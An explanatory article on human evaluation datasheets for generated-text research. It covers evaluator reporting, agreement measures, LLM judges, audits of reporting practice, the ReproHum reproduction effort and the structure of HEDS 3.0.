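# Datasheets for human evaluation of generated text: what to record about evaluators, tasks and ethics

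## Human evaluations and datasheets

A human evaluation is an experiment in which people judge, edit or use the output of a language system so that researchers can measure its quality. A human evaluation datasheet is a fixed set of questions about one such experiment, covering who the evaluators were, what they saw and did, how the researchers treated them, and how the researchers turned their answers into scores. Researchers fill in one sheet for each experiment. Because every sheet has the same questions, a reader can compare two sheets to see where the experiments differ. The best-developed example is the Human Evaluation Datasheet, or HEDS.

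Most of this work belongs to natural language generation, the study of systems that put information into words, such as summarisers, chatbots and programs that write weather reports from tables. Their output is hard to score automatically because many different texts can be equally good responses to one input. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) write in *Natural Language Generation* that evaluating a generated text is now often as hard as generating it. They still call human evaluation the field's gold standard, but acknowledge that it is slow and expensive.

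### A small experiment and its parts

Suppose a research group builds three programs that summarise news articles and runs each one on the same 100 articles, producing 300 summaries. Three evaluators each rate the fluency of every summary from 1 to 5, which gives 900 ratings. The programs' mean scores are 4.3, 4.1 and 3.6. In its paper, the group writes that "three annotators rated fluency" and names the top-scoring program as the best.

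The experiment is invented, but its size is typical. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 conference papers that used human evaluation on longer generated texts. Of the papers that reported how many evaluators they used, 32% used three, the most common number.

An evaluator is a person whose judgments are used in a human evaluation. Many papers use the broader term "annotator" instead. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) defines an annotator as anyone who assigns annotations to raw data, including people who transcribe speech. Such a person helps to make a dataset, while an evaluator in the summariser experiment helps to measure a program, and this difference matters when documenting the work.

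A quality criterion is the aspect of the output that evaluators judge. Common criteria are fluency, correctness, completeness and appropriateness. Shimorina and Belz (2022) point out in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* that two studies can both report "fluency" but have measured different things. To find out what a study measured, a reader needs its definition of the criterion, the material the evaluators saw and the way they recorded their answers.

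The scale from 1 to 5 is the rating instrument, which the evaluator uses to respond. It could instead have been a slider, a yes/no question or a choice between two summaries. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, yes/no judgments (26%) were slightly more common than pairwise choices (22%), Likert scales (22%) and numeric scales (21%). A Likert scale is a short row of labelled points, for instance from "very poor" to "very good". The instrument limits what an evaluator can express. For example, someone who has to pick the better of two summaries can't record that both are bad.

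All 900 ratings belong to one experiment, because they compare a single set of systems under a single design. If the evaluators had also rated informativeness, it would still be one experiment by Shimorina and Belz's definition, with two quality criteria.

Researchers often find evaluators through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, websites where they post small paid tasks for registered workers. Some evaluators recruited online are experts. For *PSY-STEP* (2026), a study of counselling dialogue systems, the researchers hired three mental health professionals through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Readers therefore can't infer much about the evaluators from the name of the platform.

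### Agreement between evaluators

Inter-annotator agreement measures how consistently different evaluators judge the same items. The simplest version, raw or observed agreement, is the share of items on which their judgments match. It can mislead badly when one answer is much more common than the others.

Take the 100 summaries from one program and two of the evaluators. Count a rating of 4 or 5 as "fluent" and anything lower as "not fluent", and suppose the ratings fall like this:

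| | Evaluator 2: fluent | Evaluator 2: not fluent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1: fluent | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Evaluator 1: not fluent | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The two match on 92 summaries out of 100. But each of them calls 95% of the summaries fluent, so they would match very often even if they never read a word. By chance alone both would choose "fluent" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of cases and "not fluent" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which adds up to 0.905. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for chance, divides the agreement found beyond chance by the agreement that was possible beyond chance:

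κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here, 92% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.16. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of such measures, uses the same 95-to-5 split to show that 90% raw agreement can be worse than chance. In the summariser experiment, this would happen if each evaluator marked five summaries as not fluent and no summary was marked by both. Kappa would then be about −0.05.

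A low kappa does not prove that the evaluators were careless. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so there was little to tell apart, and a few disagreements were mostly responsible for the low value. Some researchers avoid kappa for this reason. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), in which two tax-law experts rated machine-written summaries of Italian court decisions from 1 to 5, instead uses Gwet's AC2, a coefficient designed to stay stable when most ratings cluster at one point on the scale. On such a scale, a 4 against a 5 is a milder disagreement than a 1 against a 5, and weighted coefficients take this into account. Artstein and Poesio think weighted coefficients suit many tasks better but are harder to interpret. A report of "high agreement" means very little unless the paper names the coefficient, and the raw agreement is useful too. Mei and colleagues report both 81% raw agreement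 and a kappa of 0.51 for the yes/no questions in their own reading of papers.

### Human judgment beside LLM judges

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a large language model, called an LLM judge, score the outputs. Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read by hand used an LLM judge alongside human evaluators, and a fifth of those papers used it on some criteria that no person rated.

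People are still needed to check how good an LLM judge is. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) treats agreement with human judgments as a central requirement. Strong judges have agreed with people about as well as people agree with one another, but even the best deviate in systematic ways. Human evaluation is now regularly used to check judges. Mei and colleagues found that 4% of 2023 papers at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, applied both a judge and people to the same criterion. The share rose to 30% in 2024 and fell to 12% in 2025.

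*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, includes one such check. An expert labelled 320 responses, and on one of the main labels the judge agreed with the expert at a kappa of 0.52. A second expert, who independently labelled 100 of the same responses, agreed with the first at only 0.54. Without this comparison between humans, the judge's agreement would look weak, and readers could not tell that most of the difficulty lay in the labels.

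Other checks have found a bias. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 hand-labelled outputs to tune a judge and 108 more to test it. Both candidate judges were stricter on fluency than the people were, with average biases of −0.50 and −0.72, and the gap depended on the language. A shift of half a point would exceed the gap between the top two summarisers in the invented experiment. It would not change the ranking if it affected all three programs equally, but it could reverse the result if the judge marked one program down for its style.

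*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) cites work in which LLMs match or beat crowdworkers at labelling text, and other work concluding that they cannot replace human annotation. It also describes a formal way to decide, the Alternative Annotator Test, which leaves one person out of a group of annotators and checks whether the LLM matches the others as closely as that person does. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), two LLM judges passed this test, one scoring 0.89 against 0.81 for the humans and the other 0.897 against 0.885. The humans were three graduate students for each task, who labelled 50 items, so the evidence for trusting the judges comes from two quite small human studies.

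Faults in those human studies carry over to evaluations of LLM judges that rely on them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that if people gave answers on matters where they had no real opinion, a judge's agreement with those answers is meaningless. Long before LLM judges existed, Artstein and Poesio made the general point that two observers may both be wrong yet agree because they share a prejudice.

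### What "three annotators rated fluency" leaves open

Whether the ratings are there to rank summarisers or to test a judge, the sentence in the invented paper is compatible with many different experiments. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), which encourages researchers to write down their plans before they collect data, has a list of 20 questions taken from the first version of HEDS. Applied to the summarisers, questions of this kind expose choices such as these:

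- The evaluators may have been the paper's authors, students, crowdworkers or professional editors, and English may or may not have been their first language.
- They may have had a training session with worked examples, or only a link to a form.
- They may have had a definition of fluency or just the word. An evaluator who takes it to mean correct grammar will give a clumsy but correct summary a 5, and one who takes it to mean ease of reading may give it a 3.
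- They may have read each summary alone, next to the article, or next to the rival summaries. The order may have been fixed or random, and the names of the programs visible or hidden.
- Every point on the scale may have had a label, or only the two ends.
- The 100 articles may be a random sample or a selection that suited one program.
- All three may have rated all 300 summaries. If they split the work and took 100 each, nobody can calculate agreement.
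- They may have worked at their own pace or against a clock, with or without a way to report a problem.
- The researchers may have thrown out ratings that looked careless, under a rule they fixed beforehand or one they thought of later.
- The evaluators may have received a fair wage, course credit or nothing, and an ethics committee may or may not have looked at the plan.

Several of these choices could move a mean by more than the 0.2 points between the top two summarisers.

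A paper can report much of this in two paragraphs. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of systems that write emotionally supportive replies, had five evaluators with graduate training in psychology, four women and one man, from their mid-20s to early 30s. The researchers recruited them through professional networks. All were Korean nationals with enough English to read the material, and they earned about $3.50 per sample, or roughly $10.50 an hour. They evaluated 100 samples, each containing a post from a person seeking support and four replies in random order. They scored each reply on four criteria using a 5-point scale, then ranked the four replies. These details let readers raise specific doubts about the result, such as whether Korean experts reading English would judge warmth as the writer of the post would.

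### Datasheets, data statements and model cards

The word "datasheet" comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for machine learning training and test data in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Shimorina and Belz credit this proposal and two related ones from the same year as the inspiration for HEDS.

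Bender and Friedman's data statement describes a language dataset so that its users can judge how far results will generalise and which biases a system may pick up. It covers the reasons for choosing the texts, the language variety, the speakers, the situation in which they spoke or wrote, and the annotators. For annotators, it lists age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training, on the grounds that a person's background affects how they perceive what they label. The current version, which McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, still documents a dataset, but it has 17 elements and adds the number of annotators.

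A model card documents a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) envisaged one or two pages on the model's intended uses, the data used to evaluate it, and its performance, broken down by characteristics of people such as age or skin type. It left the dataset's documentation to record who annotated the data and the annotators' instructions, pay and agreement.

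Gebru and colleagues' datasheet covers why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, and how it is used, distributed and maintained. The questions that come closest to addressing the treatment of evaluators are about how much crowdworkers were paid, whether an ethics board reviewed the work and whether people consented to the use of their data.

The summariser experiment doesn't fit fully into any of these documents. A data statement could describe the 100 news articles. A model card for each program could report its mean fluency score, but the account of how three people produced that score would belong in a dataset's documentation, and the group may never have released its ratings as a dataset. If it did, a careful author could describe the rating procedure under Gebru and colleagues' question about how the data were collected, but another would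 include different details, making the two answers hard to compare. None of the three formats has a set place for the definition of fluency, the points on the scale or the order in which the summaries appeared on the screen. An evaluation experiment needs its own sheet because it links several systems, a sample of their outputs and a group of people under one design.

### Datasheets, guidance and checklists

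A datasheet records what researchers did. Best-practice guidance tells them what to do, and a checklist has them confirm that they reported something. In *Evaluating NLG systems*, van Miltenburg (2023) advises researchers to think about how they sample outputs, because the choice heavily affects the validity of the result. On a datasheet, the group would enter how it chose the 100 articles, for example that it took the first 100 of a test set. On a checklist, it would tick a box to confirm that the paper explains the selection.

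A complete datasheet can therefore describe a bad experiment. If the group had picked the articles on which its favourite program did well, an honest sheet would record that, but the reader would have to see the problem. Gebru and colleagues say explicitly that their datasheets do not verify or prove anything about a dataset. A ticked checklist guarantees even less. Mei and colleagues assessed papers on 20 yes/no criteria and gave credit for any relevant information, so a bare mention of "students" earns the same mark as a full paragraph on the evaluators' background. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes/no answers and did not want them used as a checklist.

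In practice the kinds overlap. McMillan-Major and Bender attach best practices, some binding and others only recommended, to the elements of their schema. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, in the hope that some will change their plans. The ninth of the ten steps in Van Miltenburg's guidance, on reporting materials and methods, refers readers to HEDS for the details to record.

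## The argument for standard reporting

The case for a standard sheet has five premises:

1. Human evaluations support central claims in research on generated text.
2. Their results depend on details of design.
3. Published papers leave out many of those details.
4. Often nobody can recover the details later.
5. A fixed set of questions captures them better than free prose.

If all five premises hold, researchers should fill in a sheet around the time they run the experiment, while they still have the answers. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and someone who accepts the first four could still prefer a well-written paragraph to a form.

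### What depends on human evaluation

In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues call human evaluation the "litmus test" of quality in language processing. Researchers also check automatic metrics and LLM judges against human evaluations, so a mistake in one human study can affect every later paper that relies on a metric or judge checked against it.

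Human evaluation is common, but its share is shrinking among papers that generate longer texts, where it matters most. Mei and colleagues started from 9,172 papers published between 2023 and 2025 at ACL, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and at its sister conferences. About a fifth of them generated longer texts and had people assess the output, and that fraction barely changed over the three years. But papers on longer texts became much more common. At ACL, 192 of 289 such papers (66%) had a human evaluation in 2023, compared with 351 of 806 (44%) in 2025. The argument for standard reporting therefore no longer applies directly to most new work on longer texts. It still applies indirectly to papers that rely on an LLM judge, and Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that used human evaluation to check one.

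Missing details about a human evaluation also do less damage when a paper adds 50 human ratings to a long table of automatic scores than when its main claim is that people preferred its system.

### How far design affects results

Several kinds of evidence suggest that the details of a human evaluation matter. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024. The problems it lists for human evaluation include differences in evaluators' expertise, cognitive biases, sensitivity to the rating scale and unstable system rankings.

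Results can shift a great deal even when researchers keep almost everything the same. Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, repeated an evaluation of a program that flags omissions and additions in machine translations. They used the same translations, interface and instructions as the original study, and their two evaluators were students and native speakers of German, like the original pair. The original evaluators judged that 36% of the words the program flagged as omitted really were omissions, while the new pair judged that 14% were.

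The new evaluators differed from the old ones in two known ways. They came from German universities, whereas the original pair spoke Swiss German, and one of the new evaluators studied public health instead of language processing. Either difference may have contributed to the gap, or the gap may just reflect how much people vary on a hard task. Two evaluators on each side are too few to tell. Describing each pair only as "two native speakers" would hide both differences.

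To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary one detail at a time across many experiments. ReproHum, a project in which many laboratories repeat published human evaluations, set out to do this. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) explains that the team planned to compare experiments by the number of evaluators, how demanding the task was, and whether the evaluators had training or expertise. The team had to abandon the plan, partly because it could not establish the details of enough published experiments. So there is good reason to think that design affects results, but much less evidence on which details matter most, which makes it hard to decide which questions a datasheet needs.

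### What papers leave out

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* had already documented missing details in 2020. It examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at the 2019 EMNLP conference, all of them human evaluations with Likert scales. The number of ratings per item was missing for 34% of the experiments and the number of evaluators for 28%. For 7%, readers could not work out how many items the evaluators had rated.

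Two much larger audits appeared in 2026. For one of them, Mei and colleagues first narrowed the 9,172 papers by keyword, then had three language models vote on whether each remaining paper involved generating longer texts and used human evaluation. From the 1,891 papers that passed, they drew 356 from 2024 and 2025 conferences and kept 284 after reading them. Five of the audit's authors answered 37 questions about each paper, 20 of which make up the core criteria. If a paper described several human evaluations, they coded only the first.

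Nearly all the papers named the quality criteria (98%), and most gave the number of items (85%) and evaluators (77%). About half included the instructions, and about half gave a reason for their choice of criteria. Agreement figures were reported in 46% of papers, payment in 29%, the interface or its code in 28%, and an ethics-board determination in 11%. Only about 10% gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for the human scores, and 6% described any filtering of the ratings.

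The median paper reported 7 of the 20 criteria, and five papers reported more than 13. None reported all 20, but this is less bad than it sounds, because one criterion is the use of a power analysis, which no paper had, and others don't apply to every study. Mei and colleagues expect most studies to report about 15 or 16, more than twice the median.

A power analysis is a calculation, made before the experiment, of how many items it needs to detect a difference of a given size. In the invented summariser experiment, the top two programs differ by 0.2 points. Suppose that the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1 point from article to article. With 100 articles, the standard error of the mean difference is 1/√100 = 0.1. A true difference of 0.2 would then reach significance at the usual 5% level only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the group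 would need

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1 / 0.2)² = 196 articles

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Among the papers that gave a sample size, the median was 170 items. Whether 170 is enough depends on how large a difference the paper claims and how much the scores vary, which is why the missing standard errors matter too.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covered more papers and more kinds of work. It used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to fill in 26 categories for every annotation task the model found in papers from 2018 to 2025. A task is one set of people following the same instructions on the same data, for example to evaluate a system's output or label a new dataset. The model extracted 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers.

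Papers described recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks, the evaluators' expertise for 86.5% and the number of items for 86.0%. They described guidelines (34.1%), language proficiency (24.0%) and training (18.7%) far less often, though readers need this information to judge whether the evaluators could do the job.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also scored each task by the share of applicable details that the paper reported. Agreement between annotators, for example, didn't count when there was only one annotator. Throughout the period, tasks that evaluated a system's output scored lower than tasks that built a dataset. Papers were more likely to omit recruitment, pay, training and quality control when people were evaluating a model. One plausible reason is that other researchers will use a dataset, so its makers have to explain it, while an evaluation often takes up one paragraph near the end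 of a paper about something else.

Reporting has improved, though unevenly. Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of tasks with usable guidelines rose from 20% to 40%, and the share with a stated number of annotators rose from about 50% to 68%. But the share with a stated number of annotators per item fell from 69% to 63%. The scores did not rise sharply when the ACL conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022.

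### Why the audits seem to disagree

Mei and colleagues found information about recruitment in 35% of papers, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues found it in 90.4% of tasks. The figures differ because the two audits used different codebooks, the definitions used to determine what the readers or the model should record.

| Detail | Mei and colleagues | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 35%: the paper names a recruitment platform | 90.4%: the paper names any group the annotators came from |
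| Guidelines | 52%: the paper describes the task and instructions | 34.1%: readers can get guidelines complete enough to repeat the task |
| Payment | 29%: the paper reports payment | About 56%: the paper says whether annotators were paid, or the authors did the work themselves |
| Number of items | 85% | 86.0% |

A paper that says "three graduate students rated fluency" reports recruitment under Kunilovskaya and colleagues' definition, because it names a group. Mei and colleagues looked for the recruitment platform, such as Prolific or Upwork, which this paper doesn't name. Many papers had no platform to name, since Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that only 25.0% of the tasks from 2022 to 2025 used crowdsourcing. Both figures can therefore be right. A closer match for the 90.4% is another of Mei and colleagues' criteria, any information on the evaluators' background, which 71% of papers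 met.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues used the stricter definition for guidelines and found the lower rate. Their broad payment category also counts unpaid work by authors or colleagues. If it included only tasks for which the paper gave an amount, the rate would be 28%, almost the same as Mei and colleagues' 29%. The remaining gaps may come from the samples, since one audit covers only evaluations of longer texts and the other includes datasets.

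"Reports recruitment" is as open to interpretation as "rated fluency". Anyone who compares reporting rates across audits needs each audit's definitions, just as readers of human evaluations need definitions of the criteria.

### How far to trust the audits

Both audits are themselves annotation studies, with the usual problems. Mei and colleagues measured agreement on only five papers. The readers matched the lead authors' consensus 69% of the time (kappa 0.52) on questions with a single answer from a list, and 53% (kappa 0.46) on questions with several possible answers. Later in the paper, a sample paragraph meant to show good reporting gives different figures for the same study. For yes/no questions it gives 73% and a kappa of 0.54, where the earlier figures were 81% and 0.51. For multiple choice it gives kappas of 0.25 to 0.3.

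Five papers are too few to show how reliable each rate is. Payment is easy to spot, but readers can reasonably disagree on whether a paper "includes guidelines". When Mei and colleagues had a language model answer the same questions, it matched the human readers on 88% of papers for ethics review but only 50% for guidelines, no better than chance, so they discarded its answers on guidelines. Sampling error also adds a margin of about five percentage points either way to figures such as the 29% for payment.

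To check reliability, Kunilovskaya and colleagues had 12 people label 72 tasks from 41 papers, settled the disagreements, and compared the model's labels with the final ones. The model did about as well as a person, though neither did very well. The model agreed with the final labels 79.9% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure like kappa) of 0.606. Two people working independently agreed with each other 79.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.585.

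The model's alpha varied widely between categories. It was 0.69 for training and 0.64 for language proficiency, but only 0.40 for expertise and 0.38 for recruitment. These last two categories, which the model often got wrong, have the highest reporting rates in the audit. Some of the errors are probably about which group the annotators belonged to, not whether the paper named a group, and would not change the 90.4% figure.

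The test papers may also have been too easy. The team dropped 20 of the 61 papers it first chose, either because readers could not settle how many tasks a paper contained or because a paper had too many difficult tasks. Only 9.8% of the test papers dealt with open-ended generation, compared with 44.2% of the papers in the audit. The check therefore offers the least reassurance about papers in which people judge generated text.

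Neither sample represents the whole field. Mei and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the longer-text papers their filters rejected for lacking human evaluation did include it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker", which favours papers that emphasise annotation. They compared the result with a random sample of 3,000 papers and found mostly modest differences, though a few reached 16 to 18 percentage points.

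These biases mostly make reporting look better than it is. Papers that highlight their human annotation probably describe it more fully, and Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention. A stricter audit might change individual rates by ten points or more, but it would probably not find that most papers report training, ethics review or the filtering of ratings.

### Asking the authors

Details missing from a paper would matter less if its authors could supply them on request. The ReproHum team tested whether authors could do so. In July 2022, it searched ACL and the journal TACL for papers published since 2018 that contained both "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177. It removed papers that only discussed human evaluation, studies that followed people over time, and experiments that needed specialists such as doctors or would have cost more than $2,000 in evaluator payments,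 which left 116 papers.

Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers reviewed gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the experiment. The type of evaluator was unclear in 37 papers and the number of evaluators in 59. So the review team wrote to every paper's authors to ask for details, including the interface and the texts the evaluators had seen, and sent reminders.

| Stage | Papers left |
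|---|---|
| Found by the search | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable to repeat | 116 |
| Author replied | 45 |
| Author supplied enough to continue | 20 |
| All the required details known for at least one experiment | 15 |

The abstract gives the usable share as 13%, which matches 15 of the 116 papers. Out of all 177, it would be 8%.

Of the 45 authors who replied, 16 could not send the outputs or the interface, and the correspondence with another 8 stalled. The most common reason was that the author had done the work in a previous position, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. Some authors at companies could not share material for business reasons.

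The 20 papers that went forward contained 28 experiments. For all but two, the team had to ask more questions, often several times, and for eight it never got everything it needed. In some cases it could not even find out how many evaluators there were or which outputs they had judged.

The search can't show that the details were lost in every other case, since the 71 authors who did not reply may still have had their files. But a reader who wants to know how an experiment worked is little better off when an author doesn't answer than when the author has lost the data. The sample also has limits, because a different search phrase might have found different papers, and the cut-off on cost removed some large experiments that may have had better records.

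Good documentation helps, but it may not be enough to make a study repeatable. The translation study that Plátek and colleagues repeated had precise descriptions, public code and a two-page guide for evaluators. Its interface ran on a customised version of an open-source annotation program, but the program had since changed so much that the customisation no longer worked. The older version didn't work either, because some of the software it depended on was no longer available. The team got the interface running only because the original authors had saved a snapshot of the whole system and shared it. No answer on a form could have replaced that snapshot, but a question about where the interface is stored might prompt researchers to save one.

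### Errors that came to light

The ReproHum team eventually chose six experiments to repeat. It had to examine each one closely to prepare, and found flaws, errors or bugs in five that cast doubt on whether repeating them made sense. Belz and colleagues did not name the papers, to protect the researchers' reputations, and noted that they were still finding more problems.

Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) give a fuller account in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*. By then they had found flaws in every experiment they had selected. The errors fall into three main groups:

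- **Coding errors.** In one kind of case, the software loaded the wrong system outputs. In the summariser experiment, evaluators might then rate one program's summaries under another program's name.
- **Departures from standard scientific practice.** An example is the exclusion of evaluators or responses ad hoc, without a rule fixed in advance. If the group dropped one evaluator after seeing the scores, it could change which program came first.
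- **Mistakes in the reported results.** Some numbers in the papers did not match the experimental data.

A sheet would help with some of these errors more than others. If it asks for the rule on excluding ratings, researchers have to state one or admit that they had none. But someone who has loaded the wrong outputs without noticing will still name the right ones on the sheet, and only the code and data can reveal that mistake. Thomson, Reiter and Belz therefore recommend testing the software, running pilots and registering plans in advance.

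After these discoveries, the ReproHum team changed its own study. It decided to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary, run it twice in different laboratories, and compare the two new runs with each other instead of comparing a new run with the published result. This allows a fair test of whether results recur, but it no longer tests the original experiments as their authors ran them.

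The six experiments show that errors in published experiments can go unnoticed until someone asks for the details. They are too few to give an error rate for the field, and the ReproHum team selected them partly because their details were obtainable. Experiments whose authors kept no files could have more or fewer errors.

### A form or a paragraph

Nothing so far proves that researchers need a form. They could instead write better paragraphs, as Mei and colleagues recommend. Their sample paragraph describes their own audit in about 150 words. It covers the readers, their education and training, the number of papers, the agreement figures and where to find the guidelines. It serves as a minimum template and is short enough for any paper.

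It also shows how details can be left out of prose. The paragraph does not mention pay, ethics review or how the readers settled disagreements, which are three of the 20 criteria Mei and colleagues used to assess others' work. Elsewhere they explain that their work needed no ethics review, so they had that information, and a form would have had a set place for it.

Howcroft and colleagues called for evaluation sheets in 2020, in their survey of the names that papers give to quality criteria. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) uses multiple-choice questions wherever it can because these make experiments easier to compare. When details are reported in prose, each reader has to decide what a phrase means. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' readers agreed well on details that papers state explicitly, such as payment rates (alpha 0.91) and gender (0.89). They agreed much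 less on whether the guidelines were sufficient (0.33) or how expert the annotators were (0.35), which they had to work out from incomplete descriptions. If the original researchers had chosen an answer from a list, later readers would not have to guess.

The evidence is still indirect because it shows that prose causes problems but not that a form would cause fewer. None of these studies ran a direct test, in which researchers would document similar experiments, half with a form and half in prose, and other people would try to repeat them from those records. Authors can misread a question on a form as easily as readers can misread a paragraph, and a wrong answer chosen from a list looks as authoritative as a right one. Mei and colleagues also observe that authors usually complete such checklists and sheets without outside verification.

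A fixed set of questions can miss details its designers did not foresee. Belz and colleagues sometimes learned by chance that researchers had taken an extra step that nobody could have guessed from their earlier answers. A form needs an open box for such details, and filling it in takes the same judgment as writing prose. A form seems most useful for details that recur in every experiment, with prose for the rest. The last of the five premises has the weakest support.

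### Silence does not mean neglect

One objection to the audits is that researchers may do things they don't report. For example, a group can train its evaluators for a week and leave that out to save space. Kunilovskaya and colleagues accept this. They treat missing information as a gap in transparency and draw no conclusion about what researchers did. An earlier audit, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), instead assumed that no power analysis had been done if a paper mentioned neither a power analysis nor an effect size estimate.

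Whether a missing detail was probably never done or just not reported depends on the detail. A power analysis justifies the sample size and makes a paper look stronger, so researchers who have done one have good reason to mention it. But many researchers will have paid their evaluators and thought it irrelevant to the result. We can therefore infer very little about how many evaluators went unpaid from the fact that 71% of papers don't mention payment.

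The ReproHum correspondence provides rare evidence about details that papers leave out. According to what authors could supply, none of the 28 experiments held an explicit training session for evaluators, and only one included a practice session. Evaluators may have had some other preparation, since Belz and colleagues classed four of the experiments as both training evaluators and requiring expertise. In this small sample, then, experiments with no reported training session usually had none, though about three quarters of the 28 gave evaluators instructions or definitions of the criteria.

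The objection is a good reason not to read the audits as a record of bad practice, but it does not weaken the case for a sheet. If a group trained its evaluators but did not report it, readers will trust its ratings less than they should. When a paper does not mention training, readers also cannot tell whether the group did none or forgot to report it. A sheet that includes a question about training, with "no" as a possible answer, lets them distinguish the two.

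### Complete reports of poor experiments

Another objection is that a complete sheet can still describe a bad experiment. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (2024) sorts defects in instructions to evaluators into eight categories. In the study, people looked for these defects in guidelines from published papers and from language models. One category is ethical issues, illustrated by a guideline that tells evaluators to judge the comments on a public social media post. The improved version gives them anonymised comments that the researchers collected with the users' consent. Under either audit's codebook, a paper that printed the faulty version in full could get the same credit as one that printed the improved version.

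Disclosure makes faults easier to find, although a long, neat sheet may also make a weak experiment look rigorous. Plátek and colleagues repeated a study whose code was public and found a bug in the script. When a sentence had several flagged passages, the script overwrote all but the evaluators' last judgment. The fix restored 54 judgments to the original results, less than 4% of the data, and made little difference to the conclusions. If the script had been private, nobody outside the original team could have known whether the bug was harmless.

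Reviewers still need to check what a datasheet records. In *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, Reiter (2024) blames flawed experiments on a research culture that puts too little weight on running and reporting them carefully. He suspects that evaluations with automatic metrics may be just as bad, although the flaws he helped to find all came from human evaluations. As a first step, he proposes that reviewers, at least at journals, change what they look for. With a datasheet, reviewers could ask why researchers chose a particular set of 100 articles or dropped an evaluator, and could do so before the paper appears, while the researchers still have their files.

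## The Human Evaluation Datasheet

The current version of HEDS is an online questionnaire, which Belz and Thomson (2025) present in *HEDS 3.0*. It has five parts:

| Part | What researchers enter | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. References and resources | The paper, the experiment within it, shared materials, contact details | 9 |
| 2. Evaluated systems | Input, output, task and languages | 5 |
| 3. Output sample, evaluators and design | How many outputs, who judged them and under what conditions | 23 |
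| 4. Quality criteria | What the evaluators judged and how they responded | 21 per criterion |
| 5. Ethics | Ethical approval, personal data and impact assessments | 4 |

Researchers answer the 21 questions in part four once for each quality criterion, and the other 41 questions only once. An experiment with *k* criteria therefore has 41 + 21*k* questions. The invented summariser experiment, which assesses only fluency, has 62, and an experiment with four criteria has 125.

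Despite the preference for multiple choice, researchers have to type most of the answers. Only 19 of the 41 general questions and 8 of the 21 questions about each criterion come with a list of options. An evaluation with four criteria therefore has 51 multiple-choice questions and 74 text boxes. Many of the boxes need only a name, a number or a web address, but others, such as the one on training, need a description in prose.

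In part one of the datasheet, researchers link to the paper and any shared materials, and identify the experiment by its section or table. They also give contact details for the person completing the sheet and for the contact author.

### One sheet for each experiment

All the judgments in an experiment share one design, and Belz and Thomson add that researchers must collect them at the same time. If the summariser group later hired two journalists to check the same summaries for factual errors, that would be a second experiment with its own sheet, because the evaluators, instructions and quality checks would differ. On a combined sheet, a reader could not tell which answers applied to which experiment.

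According to Shimorina and Belz in version 1.0, researchers are probably trying to fit two experiments on one sheet if they want to write that they did one thing in one part of the experiment and something else in another.

Each criterion needs its own copy of part four, even within one experiment. The same evaluators might rate fluency from 1 to 5 and answer yes or no on factual accuracy, and the two criteria would then have different definitions, scales and agreement scores. If both used the same scale, the researchers would have to enter some answers twice. Shimorina and Belz accept this repetition because nobody can predict which answers will be the same. They add that part four could be much shorter if the field had standard names and definitions for its criteria.

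### The systems

Part two describes the type of system, not its name or how it works. For input and output, researchers tick the types that all the evaluated systems share, such as structured data, a single sentence, a document, a dialogue, speech or images. The number of items doesn't matter, so the input type for a system that summarises ten reports at once is still "text: document". Version 3.0 also counts prompts as input.

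The list of tasks has 19 named options and "other". Some cover a whole application, such as machine translation, question answering or summarisation. Others are single steps in a modular system, such as choosing the words for a given meaning. The subject area doesn't affect the choice of task, so programs that write weather reports or financial reports from tables both count as data-to-text generation.

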